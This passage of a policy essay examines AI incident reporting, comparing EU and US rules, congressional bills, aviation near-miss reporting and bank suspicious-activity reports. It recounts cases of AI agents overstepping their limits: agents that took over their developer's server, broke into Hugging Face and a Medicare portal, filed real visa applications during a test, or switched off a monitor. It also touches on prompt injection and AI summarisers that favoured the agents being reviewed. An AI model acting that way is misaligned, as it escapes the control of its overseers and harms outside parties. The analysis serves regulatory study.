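The August letters show how a company could answer a regulator's questions fully and still leave it uninformed. The Commission asked how companies monitor models that are on the market. A full and honest account of how OpenAI monitors ChatGPT would not have mentioned the internal test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

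The AI Office has little information about internal models. Developers must give the Office a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results when they put the model on the market. Kwon and Casper note that when a model is kept internal, the Office mainly receives the company's safety framework, a high-level description of procedures. Officials can read the whole framework without learning which models exist, so they may not know which one to ask about.

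The November questions were better because they were open. An official can ask how many incidents there have been without having heard of any of them. Suppose that a developer's agents have caused 20 incidents, that the developer has detected 12, and that the AI Office has heard of 5. Detailed questions about those 5 will produce details only on them, while a request for a full list can produce all 12 if the company counts incidents the same way the Commission does. However the AI Office words its questions, the developer can't report the 8 incidents it hasn't detected. Virkkunen seems to have met this problem. She said that the AI Office had received incident reports but had no overall picture, partly because companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that it had learned of some cases from the press.

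Information requests are also slow. If the second round went out on 6 November, OpenAI had known about its part in the Hugging Face attack for 109 days when the Commission asked how many incidents there had been. An official dealing with an agent that is still active can't wait that long and would have to rely on the first report. Requests are more useful afterwards, to fill gaps in the updates or to ask why two companies describe similar events differently.

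The AI Office has also opened channels for tips that could help it decide what information to request. People who work with a provider can send evidence through a secure whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on someone else's model can report breaches through a separate channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If a tip named an internal model, an official could demand that model's test results.

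The answers still need checking, since a company can reply to every question and still mislead a regulator, as the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant did. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results. The Commission's power to evaluate models would help it verify test results, but only while the model is still available. In the Hugging Face case, the main model was no longer available when METR investigated.

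## Federal reporting in the United States, from compute reports to near misses

In 2023 the United States government began to collect information similar to what the AI Office lacks on internal models. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed that October, required companies to report on powerful models whether or not they planned to release them. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes the order as an early step towards treating frontier models as national security assets.

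### Reports triggered by computing power

The duty applied to any company that was training, or planned to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, the threshold that California later used in SB 53. The company had to describe its training plans, state who held the model's weights, explain how it protected them from theft, and submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Owners of computing clusters capable of $10^{20}$ operations per second had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

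In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed making the reports quarterly. A company would notify the bureau of every training run or cluster above the thresholds, whether under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

Asking about plans mattered because training can be quick. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at full speed, performs $10^{26}$ operations in

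$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{20}} = 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 12 days. Real clusters waste much of their capacity, but even at 40 per cent the run would take only 29 days. A company could start and finish a reportable model between two quarterly reports, and officials would hear of it beforehand only if the company had reported the plan.

These reports could have shown officials which models existed inside a company. Reporting depended only on the amount of computing used, so a developer could not avoid it by keeping a model private. In July 2026, up-to-date reports might have listed the research model that broke into Hugging Face, along with its test results, though the model might have been missing if OpenAI had made it by retraining an existing one with little extra computing. Officials would still have known nothing about the agents' message board or the alerts of 27 June and 5 July,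 because the order required companies to report plans, protections and tests, not incidents.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalized its proposal. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. Five months later, no federal order required developers to report what they were building. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), published that month, argued for systems that collect reports of harm after a model's release, on the grounds that even perfectly designed policies can't prevent every accident.

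### From voluntary access to a demand for disclosure

According to the trade news site MeriTalk, Trump's own order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and it ruled out compulsory licences. Officials can use early access to find out what a model can do, but not what it has already done in the developer's own tests. A model that nobody plans to release may never enter the scheme.

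The scheme soon looked less voluntary. In June the government restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, because of a way to bypass its safeguards. The Cairo Review reports that the warning apparently came from Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, and that Anthropic maintained the problem was limited. *What Should Be Done*, an essay written that month by a former White House staffer, argues that the order had in practice created a licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. If so, developers have a reason to show the government less, because anything they volunteer might delay a release.

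In late September six companies signed the White House accord, a page of voluntary commitments. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board among the accord's "four layers of controls and audits". These would inform each company's directors but not the government.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. (The administration now calls AI "super intelligence".) After Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed real visa applications during a test, the task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it assigned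 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a process for reporting incidents.

"Immediately" is a weak deadline unless someone defines when the reporting period starts. Even in the Medicare case, OpenAI could have claimed that it wrote as soon as it had finished checking the facts. Clayton said on 17 October that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its recommendations are due within 120 days of its creation, by 1 February 2027. Scott Kupor, its vice chair, wants the government to check companies' safety claims as well as receive them. He told CNBC, "We're not just going to sit around", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

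The task force does not closely match the impartial recipient that Kolt and colleagues recommend. Michael's department buys AI models, and early in 2026 it had a public dispute with Anthropic over their military use. Another of the task force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers. A developer's lawyer would probably consider both leaders' roles before approving a frank report.

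### What counts as a control incident

The day after that meeting, three agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and evaluate AI agents. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards but does not regulate, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA said the practices were meant particularly for agents with reduced safeguards or agents the public can't use. Those are the models that are hardest to cover under California's law and the EU's rules.

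The document defines a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any "adversarial source" directed it. A near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but carries a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one, according to the definition quoted in National Law Review. Hoefer notes that an event can count even if it harms nobody outside the developer.

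| Example | Control incident? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A web page hides a command to email out a user's files, and an agent that reads the page obeys | No | An attacker directed the action |
| The same agent then switches off its monitor, which the attacker had not asked for | Probably | Nobody directed that step |
| Agents take over a server that belongs to their own developer, as OpenAI's apparently did on 5 July | Yes | The definition requires no harm to outsiders |
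| An agent breaks into the Medicare portal | Yes, through the word "implicit" | The portal's defences were Services Australia's, but OpenAI's research task implicitly excluded break-ins |
| An agent tries a stolen password on a system outside its task, and the password has expired | At least a near miss | Only luck kept the agent out |
| An agent ignores an instruction about formatting | No | The action is not significant |

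Excluding agents misled by an attacker makes sense when the aim is to learn from incidents. Such attacks, called prompt injection, call for better defences against hostile text, while an agent that leaves its task on its own may need different training. But the two kinds of incident can look identical on the first day. A developer that sees an agent sending files to a stranger may need a week of reading logs to find out whether someone told it to.

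The classification also affects who is told about the event. Under the practices, organisations should first meet their legal duties, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and then voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with centres at NIST and the NSA. Michael's process also covers hacks and jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards. A developer that is still unsure of the cause could report to several places, and an urgent message sent to the wrong one risks the problem seen with Services Australia's inbox. The safest course is to send the same short notice to all of them and classify the event later.

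The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. Many of the roughly 700 agents joined after reading messages from other agents, and one agent was assigning work to the rest. If those other agents count as an adversarial source, most of the attackers were following an adversary's instructions. But OpenAI could use the phrase "one or more" agents to treat the whole group as the actor, and nobody had instructed the group to attack Hugging Face. A short clarification from NIST would remove the doubt.

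The advice on what to write is good. A voluntary report should focus on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, not just on the compromised system. OpenAI's email to Australia did nearly the reverse. Developers should also notify third parties whose systems an agent used on its way to the final target, which would include the four services where OpenAI's agents entered accounts during the Hugging Face attack. The public should get details as early as feasible, where appropriate.

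Much of the legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents has not yet taken effect. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours, but the rule that would put it into effect was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). MeriTalk also reports that NIST plans to extend its general handbook on incidents to cover AI malfunctions and to examine what AI reports should contain, but that its road map has no deadlines. The guidance on AI may therefore also take a while.

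### Near misses, and why companies keep them quiet

The aviation industry learned the value of reporting near misses after a crash in 1974. On 1 December, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly cleared the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for passing the warning to TWA's pilots.

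AI developers are in a similar position when one discovers that its agents can get round a common kind of barrier. Hoefer adds that near misses can show what nearly fails again and again, while an accident shows what failed once. Counting near misses can also reveal a change in risk sooner than counting harmful incidents. Suppose developers have one harmful incident and 300 near misses a year, the ratio in the healthcare estimate that Wei and Heim cite, and a new generation of agents doubles both. Near misses would rise from about 25 a month to about 50. Chance alone would usually move a count of 25 by about 5, its square root, so officials would notice the increase within a month or two. Harmful incidents would rise from one a year to two, which could easily be due to chance.

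This works only if developers' willingness to report stays the same. A rise in voluntary reports might just mean that one company has become more honest.

Honest reporting exposes a company to legal risk because a useful report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same facts. A near miss hurts nobody, so nobody can sue for damages at the time, but if a similar failure causes harm the following year, the old report proves that the company knew of the risk. A report that raised the chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit by two percentage points would cost the company $2 million on average, as much as the whole benefit of hiding an event in the earlier example. The company would bear that cost even though the report's lessons would go mostly to competitors.

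The October practices do little about this. National Law Review notes that they do not address legal privilege, the rule that keeps communications with lawyers out of court, and advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. Companies that follow this advice will probably write the most informative account of an incident for their lawyers and a less detailed one for NIST. Clayton wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies, but he also gives them a reason to hold back when he says of a product that hacks a website, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

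### How aviation protects a frank report

After the Dulles crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the programme in 1976 and still runs it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a form with their name and telephone number on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts may ring the reporter for details. They then return the strip as proof of the report, remove anything else that identifies the people involved, and put the rest into a public database. They also send alerts about urgent hazards to those who can fix them.

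The reporter gets limited immunity in return. The FAA may not use a report to punish its author unless the report concerns an accident or a crime, and NASA passes those reports on with names attached. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation. But it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years.

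Removing names would protect AI developers much less than pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a story about a misread altitude could come from almost anyone, whereas the EU Code's drafters expected it to cover only 5 to 15 companies. If there are ten developers and a report contains three unrelated details that each fit half of them, an average of $10 \times (1/2)^3 = 1.25$ companies will match all three. An account of a highly persistent model that escaped from a hacking test would identify the model's developer to anyone who reads the news. NIST could remove more detail or publish reports in batches months later, but other developers need the details promptly.

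Immunity also gives an AI developer less reason to report than it gives a pilot. Its value is roughly the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty, $q \times s$ in the earlier notation. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace shows up on radar. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent and a suspension would cost the pilot $10,000, filing the form is worth $2,000 and takes perhaps half an hour. A near miss inside a company might have only a 1 per cent chance of being discovered, so even a $1 million penalty makes immunity worth only $10,000, which may not cover the lawyers' time. If no law requires the report, there is no penalty for staying silent. Inspections or embedded evaluators would make immunity more attractive by raising the chance that near misses are discovered.

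The aviation system also depends on individuals such as pilots, who can report a mistake without asking the airline. An engineer who did the same at an AI company would be disclosing the employer's secrets, and has no licence that the government could offer to protect.

NASA's role would be easier to copy. NIST has technical staff and no power to punish, so it could collect reports of near misses and publish the lessons while another agency received the mandatory reports. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, makes a similar distinction between the continuous exchange of safety knowledge and formal notices to a designated authority. Dividing the work between two agencies would address Wei and Heim's doubt that one system can serve both learning and accountability, but it would fail if information passed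 freely from one agency to the other. Developers might worry about the NSA in particular, since it receives voluntary reports alongside NIST and, as The Cairo Review notes, has both offensive and defensive missions.

### The bills in Congress

Because names are hard to hide in this industry, more of the protection would have to come from the law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Nathaniel Moran, goes furthest in providing it. The bill competes with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by the Republican Jay Obernolte with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors, and with two proposals that rely more on tests. Congress had passed none of them by 1 December 2026.

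| Proposal | What developers would report | How fast | Status on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Attempts by a model to escape control, thefts of weights, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | 7 days; sooner if serious harm is imminent or continuing | Text of 23 June, without a bill number |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Critical safety incidents, mostly without a requirement of harm | 72 hours | In committee since 23 July; Trahan is rewriting it |
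| American AI Security Act | Training, safety tests and release plans, with access to the model | Before release | In committee after its introduction on 10 November |
| Anthropic's draft | Major safety incidents; outside evaluators would report imminent risks | 72 hours for the evaluators | Private draft, not introduced |

Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department would decide which developers and models are covered. Each report would have to give the date of discovery, which California's form does not require, and developers would have to add new information as it emerged. The near-miss clause is narrow. It applies when a serious risk came to nothing "only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer, such as a user's lack of skill. It would not apply if the last of five safeguards stopped an agent after the other four had failed, even though other developers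 would want to know about that event and the October definition of a near miss would cover it. The bill partly makes up for this by making a model's attempts to deceive evaluators or gain unauthorised access reportable in themselves.

Under the bill, a court could not admit the report as evidence against the developer that sent it, and plaintiffs could not obtain it, or material created solely to prepare it, through discovery. They could still sue using other evidence. This addresses developers' fear of incriminating themselves, and it is broader than the aviation rule because it makes no exception for accidents or crimes. The bill also bars governments from using the information to regulate the developer, but allows agencies to use it to prevent a risk to public safety. An order to switch off a dangerous model might count as regulating the developer or as preventing such a risk. Officials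 would need to know which before a crisis, or they could lose days arguing.

The maximum penalty for failing to report is $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate offence. If Commerce sought the maximum for every day, a developer that concealed an event for more than 100 days would face over $200 million in penalties, enough to make reporting the better choice even in the earlier example of an event hidden inside a company. Commerce could also demand records and testimony, which California's Office of Emergency Services can't do under SB 53.

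The FRONTIER Act uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the requirement of death or injury for stolen weights and for loss of control. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would receive the reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The under secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set up a confidential way to send them, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026). The deadline for reporting an incident would be 72 hours, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill's list of definitions does not explain "loss of control", so it is unclear whether the bill would have brought a warning before the Hugging Face attack. If the phrase covers the takeover of OpenAI's own server on 5 July, a report would have been due before the agents entered Hugging Face. Under Moran's seven-day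 deadline, the report would have been due on 12 July, the day after they entered, unless Commerce had required it sooner.

The other two proposals would add information that doesn't depend on an incident. The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to a model before its release. The agency would have 30 days to review it, with a possible 30 more, and the developer could release the model if the agency missed its deadline. Officials would probably learn more about dangerous capabilities from these reviews than from any incident report, but the bill doesn't cover models that are never released. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft would require registered outside evaluators to warn Commerce of an imminent risk within 72 hours. METR and Redwood had no such duty at OpenAI. The draft would also override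 some state laws on incident reporting, so a developer that reported to Commerce might not have to tell California as much.

Any bill that the current Congress has not passed by early January will lapse. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no step on the FRONTIER Act since it was introduced and referred to two House committees on the same day. Democrats won both chambers in November. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte on a version that expands incident reporting and overrides only state laws that are less strict, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Moran and more than two dozen other House members have formed a caucus that plans to find out about AI incidents by calling its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community.

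## Bank alerts on suspicious transactions and the cost of reporting too much

Most of the reforms planned in Canberra, Sacramento and Washington would bring governments more reports about AI. American banks already send the federal government millions of reports a year about possible crimes, and some economists argue that excess reports leave officials worse informed. Banks, like AI developers, see activity that the government can't, but they mostly report on their customers, while AI developers report on themselves.

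Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks file two main kinds of report. They file a currency transaction report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. This trigger requires no judgement, and criminals can avoid it by splitting a large deposit into smaller ones, which is called structuring. In 1996 the government added the suspicious activity report (SAR), which a bank must file when it suspects a crime. This requirement applies to transactions of $5,000 or more, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The economist Előd Takáts explains in a 2006 draft of *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* that the authorities left "suspicious" vague on purpose. The vagueness gives launderers no simple rule to work around, and it makes banks keep learning how laundering is done.

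### What happens to 4.8 million reports

The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, describes a process much like the reporting chain. Software or an employee raises an alert, and staff sort the alerts, decide which ones to report, and write and file suspicious activity reports (SARs). Banks don't report most alerts. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large banks by their lobby group, counted about 16 million alerts and 640,000 SARs in 2017, or 4 per 100 alerts.

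The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 4.8 million SARs, about 13,000 a day, along with 21.5 million cash reports. FinCEN keeps these reports in a database that 464 agencies can search, so the typical reader of a SAR is probably an investigator who has searched for a suspect's name.

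There seems to be no public figure for how many SARs officials read. The best evidence comes from FinCEN, the banks' survey and GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024).

| Measure | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Searches of the database, fiscal 2025 (FinCEN) | 63.9 million | Counts searches, not reports read |
| Cash reports opened through FinCEN's portal, of those filed in 2014–2023 (GAO) | 5.4% | Covers cash reports, not SARs |
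| SARs that led investigators to contact the bank, 2017 (Bank Policy Institute) | Median of 4% | Only large banks that keep count; investigators can use a SAR without contacting the bank |
| Criminal tax investigations that began with a report in the database, fiscal 2025 (FinCEN) | 11.7% | One agency |
| Database users who find the data valuable, fiscal 2025 (FinCEN) | 91% | About 1,400 replies; GAO had earlier judged FinCEN's user surveys unreliable |

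Even the number of reports opened doesn't reliably show how many were useful. Investigators can download 5,000 reports at once without looking at any of them, or read the main facts on a results page without opening a report. GAO found that in fiscal 2023 investigators opened 52 per cent of the cash reports that named more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3 per cent of all cash reports. Reports with long lists of names match more searches, but some officials said they were hard to interpret and produced false matches.

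SARs probably get more attention than cash reports. Between 2019 and 2022, banks and other firms reported structuring more than 900,000 times a year. Investigators opened structuring reports through the portal more than 450,000 times a year, though they may have opened some reports more than once.

Investigators mostly use the database to learn more about people they already suspect, as the figures on tax crime show most clearly. In fiscal 2025, 88.6 per cent of the criminal investigations that the tax authority opened had at least one report on the main suspect, but only 11.7 per cent began with a report. That use is valuable, but a government in a crisis needs reports that alert it to something it did not suspect.

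Banks seldom find out which of their reports helped. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) explains that law enforcement agencies usually don't record whether a report was useful, so FinCEN can't tell the banks. Many agencies that could use the reports also lack direct access to them. According to GAO figures in American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*, more than 85 per cent of federal law enforcement offices can search the database themselves, but only 1 per cent of local agencies can.

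Banks and FinCEN disagree about how long a suspicious activity report (SAR) takes. FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours, while the Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Survey Finds FinCEN Significantly Underestimates SAR Filing Demands* (2024) put it at 21.41 hours. At these rates, 4.8 million SARs a year would take between 9.5 million and 103 million hours. The higher figure comes from only 15 respondents, so it may not hold for smaller firms, and the Bank Policy Institute wants lighter rules.

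### How fines for silence can make reports useless

A bank that reports too little risks a fine, but one that reports too much risks almost nothing. In an article published in 2011, Takáts showed where this can lead. The 2006 draft sets out the model in steps:

1. The bank checks a transfer and gets a signal, which is either suspicious or not. The signal is often right but never certain.
2. The bank decides whether to report. A report is too short to convey everything the bank knows, so officials learn only that the bank reported the transfer or that it did not.
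3. Officials decide how hard to investigate. They put more effort into transfers that are more likely to be laundering.
4. If officials prove laundering in a transfer that the bank did not report, they fine the bank. They never fine it for reporting an innocent customer. (Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, was once the subject of a false report.)

Consider a transfer that looks innocent to the bank. Let $a$ be the chance that it is laundering after all, $g$ the chance that officials would then prove it without a report, $F$ the fine, and $w$ the cost of writing a report. The bank reports the transfer anyway when

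$$a \times g \times F > w.$$

Once the fine for failing to report is high enough, the bank reports every transfer. Officials then know no more than if it had reported none.

A hypothetical example shows how much officials can lose. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 transfers are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90 per cent of the time. The bank finds 10,800 transfers suspicious, and 900 of these, or 1 in 12, are laundering. Of the other 89,200 transfers, 100 are laundering, or 1 in 892. Suppose also that officials have a 74 per cent chance of proving a case of laundering if the bank reports the transfer and a 1 per cent chance if it doesn't. If the bank reports only the suspicious transfers, officials prove about 670 of the 1,000 cases.

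If a report costs $100 to write, the bank starts to report everything when the fine passes

$$F = \frac{w}{a \times g} = \frac{100}{(1/892) \times 0.01} = \$8.92 \text{ million}.$$

Every transfer then looks the same to officials, with a 1 in 100 chance of being laundering. In the model, they investigate in proportion to that chance, so they have about a 9 per cent chance of proving each case and prove about 90 cases instead of 670.

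A very low fine fails too, because the bank then has no reason to check its customers. If each check costs $10, the fine in this example has to be at least about $231,000 for the bank to check. As the fine rises from zero, successful prosecutions first increase and then fall back to their original level.

Takáts proposes several remedies. The government could lower fines, or promise a temporary exemption to banks with good reporting records. It could also charge a fee for each report, so that banks send only those worth the fee, and return the proceeds to the industry. If technology makes reports cheaper to write, the fee should rise. Fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because officials investigate more harmful crimes more thoroughly and so catch more of the banks that fail to report. The old fine may then be enough to make a bank report everything.

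The evidence for the model is suggestive but not strong. Takáts points out that FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004 and that reports multiplied, while federal prosecutions for money laundering declined after a peak in 1999. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001, and Takáts himself calls the evidence scattered. The growth in reports also came partly from automated monitoring, according to GAO, which told Congress in 2010 that banks' SARs had risen from about 163,000 in 2000 to 732,000 in 2008.

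Italian data gives a reason to doubt that pressure on banks always produces bad reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, particularly if the authorities took action after the inspection, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts' model if Italian banks had been reporting too little, but it means that a rise in reports is not in itself a sign that banks are reporting too much.

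### Why AI developers may report too much and too little

Takáts wants moderate fines because banks are "honest informants" rather than the criminals. That is only partly true of AI developers, who are often reporting on their own failures. Banks responded to a vague rule by reporting more, but US car manufacturers, who also report on their own failures, took advantage of vague rules to report less.

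A heavy penalty could lead an AI developer to report trivial events and still hide a serious one. In the earlier example of an event hidden inside a company, a $200 million penalty means that staying silent costs $2 million on average, about as much as reporting, so the company has no clear reason to report. If a trivial event costs $5,000 in staff time to report and embarrasses nobody, the company gains by reporting it whenever the chance that the regulator will later decide the law covered it is above 1 in 400. The regulator could receive hundreds of trivial notices and still miss the event it most needed to know about.

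Takáts' reporting fee would not help here, because it would make an honest confession even more expensive. Inspections would allow a lower penalty, but they wouldn't stop the trivial notices. To deal with those, officials need either a narrower reporting trigger or a way to find the serious reports among the rest.

### What officials can find in 100 reports

Suppose that developers' monitoring software records 10,000 anomalies in a month, 20 of them serious, and that officials have time to examine 100 reports. A narrow reporting trigger produces 60 reports, covering 12 of the serious anomalies, while a broad one produces 2,000 reports, covering 19.

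| Trigger and method | Reports received | Serious events among them | Reports examined | Serious events found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 60 | 12 | All 60 | 12 |
| Broad, examined at random | 2,000 | 19 | 100 | 0.95 on average |
| Broad, with an honest ranking by the developer | 2,000 | 19 | The top 100 | 15 |
| Broad, with the serious events ranked last | 2,000 | 19 | The top 100 | 0 |

With the broad trigger, officials receive reports of seven more serious events but find eleven fewer, because a random sample of 100 contains on average only $19 \times 100/2{,}000 = 0.95$ of them. If the developer ranks its reports honestly, the broad trigger works better than the narrow one as long as the top 100 include at least 13 serious events. In Takáts' terms, the developer then passes on its signal as well as the fact that it has reported.

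But the developer has the most to lose from an honest ranking. Officials can test the ranking by examining the top 60 reports and 40 others chosen at random. If the developer has put all 19 serious events near the bottom, the 40 random reports have about a one in three chance of including at least one. If it does this every month, officials have about a 90 per cent chance of finding one within six months. A single misplaced report is weak evidence of dishonesty, since even the honest ranking leaves four serious events outside the top 100, but several would be hard to explain. A false ranking is also riskier for the developer than silence, because the government keeps a dated copy. If a victim later comes forward, officials can see that the developer knew of the event and ranked it 1,800th.

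Officials can also keep two queues. If they first examine all 60 reports under the narrow trigger and then 40 of the other 1,940, they find the same 12 serious events each month and occasionally one more, so the broad trigger no longer does any harm.

### How wide AI triggers should be

Wei and Heim, affiliated with RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), count near misses as incidents. Their working definition would be very broad as a legal trigger, and they don't claim that officials could apply it as it stands.

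The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues in an issue brief for a narrower requirement, under which companies would have to report events that meet concrete thresholds or categories of harm. It says voluntary channels generally suit near misses better. It also warns that broad definitions could produce so many reports that officials miss the ones they need to act on, which is essentially Takáts' argument. A similar proposal, described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, would require companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses would be voluntary.

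The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they gain from a narrow trigger whether or not the argument is right. The worked example supports keeping reports of near misses out of the urgent queue, but it doesn't justify making those reports voluntary. A government could require companies to report near misses separately and less urgently, perhaps once a month.

The Forum has a better argument for voluntary channels, which is that companies share less if they fear penalties. Since March 2025 its members have had an agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum reports that this has led to concrete safety improvements. But it says it is still exploring sharing with governments. If one developer discloses a near miss to the others, they may be able to fix the same flaw without any government learning of it.

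A trigger between the narrow and broad ones may work better than either. In the example, the broad trigger produces 1,940 more reports than the narrow one and catches 7 more serious events, or about 277 extra reports per extra event. If lawmakers could find wording that added only 40 reports and 4 serious events to the narrow trigger's totals, officials could examine all 100 reports and would find 16 serious events, more than by any method in the table. The trigger suggested earlier for California, an agent gaining administrator-level control of a computer without permission, might come close to this. It leaves much less to a lawyer's judgement than the "reasonably foreseeable" risk in the federal definition of a near miss.

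The banks' experience suggests that the wording of a reporting rule matters more here than its numerical limits. GAO calculated that adjusting the $10,000 threshold for inflation would have cut cash reports by at least 90 per cent a year. For suspicious activity reports, where the bank has to judge what is suspicious, doubling the dollar threshold would have cut the number in 2018 by only 21 per cent.

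Near-miss reports can also be useful to a government that never reads most of them. Officials can count them and, after an attack, search them, much as tax investigators search bank reports. When Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server, a search of past notices might have connected it with the takeover of OpenAI's own server earlier that month, if OpenAI had filed a notice listing the servers involved. A short form with model names, servers and dates would be enough for such a search.

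Regulators could also give AI developers the feedback that banks lack. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an official could tell each one every month which of its reports had been useful and which had wasted time. Reporting is concentrated even in banking, where FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* attributes about 45 per cent of SARs to the ten largest filers.

### Could software read them all?

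A language model could read all 2,000 reports in the example, which weakens the case for a narrow trigger. Language models also weaken Takáts' assumption that reports are necessarily too short to convey what the company knows, because a developer could attach its logs and the regulator's software could search them for the signal.

How much this helps depends on how many false alarms the software raises. Suppose it flags 80 per cent of the 19 serious reports and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 1,981 others. That produces about 114 flagged reports, and officials who examine 100 of them will find about 13 serious events, one more than with the narrow trigger. If the software wrongly flags 10 per cent, they will find only about 7. The software beats the narrow trigger only if it wrongly flags less than about 5.6 per cent. Banks' experience with automated alerts is not encouraging, since only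 4 of every 100 alerts lead to a SAR.

Software that reads reports can also make mistakes that are hard to notice. When METR and Redwood's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to summarise agents' transcripts, the summaries often favoured the agents. A developer that knew which model the regulator used could test its wording on the same model before filing, and choose a version the model didn't flag.

Developers can automate their reporting too. If a model drafts each notice, the cost of reporting falls to almost nothing, and by Takáts' inequality a company will then report events that it has hardly any reason to suspect. Thousands of notices in the same cautious language would give the regulator's software little information to analyze, unless companies also sent the logs.

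More computing power also can't replace the people who have to call the developer, question its engineers and decide whether to restrict a model. They need to know how often the software is wrong before they rely on it in a crisis. A regulator can find out by running it on old reports, but only if someone has recorded which of those reports turned out to matter. American law enforcement agencies usually haven't done this for bank reports.

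## A simple and a detailed measure of bank safety

Banks report to supervisors on their customers and on how well they themselves could absorb losses, which they can express as a simple ratio or a complicated one. So many banks failed or needed rescuing in the 2008 crisis that researchers could check which ratio had better predicted these outcomes. Nobody can yet run such a test on reports about AI models.

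### Two ratios for one bank

A bank's capital is the money its owners have put in or left in, and it absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio is capital divided by risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky assets count for more than safe ones.

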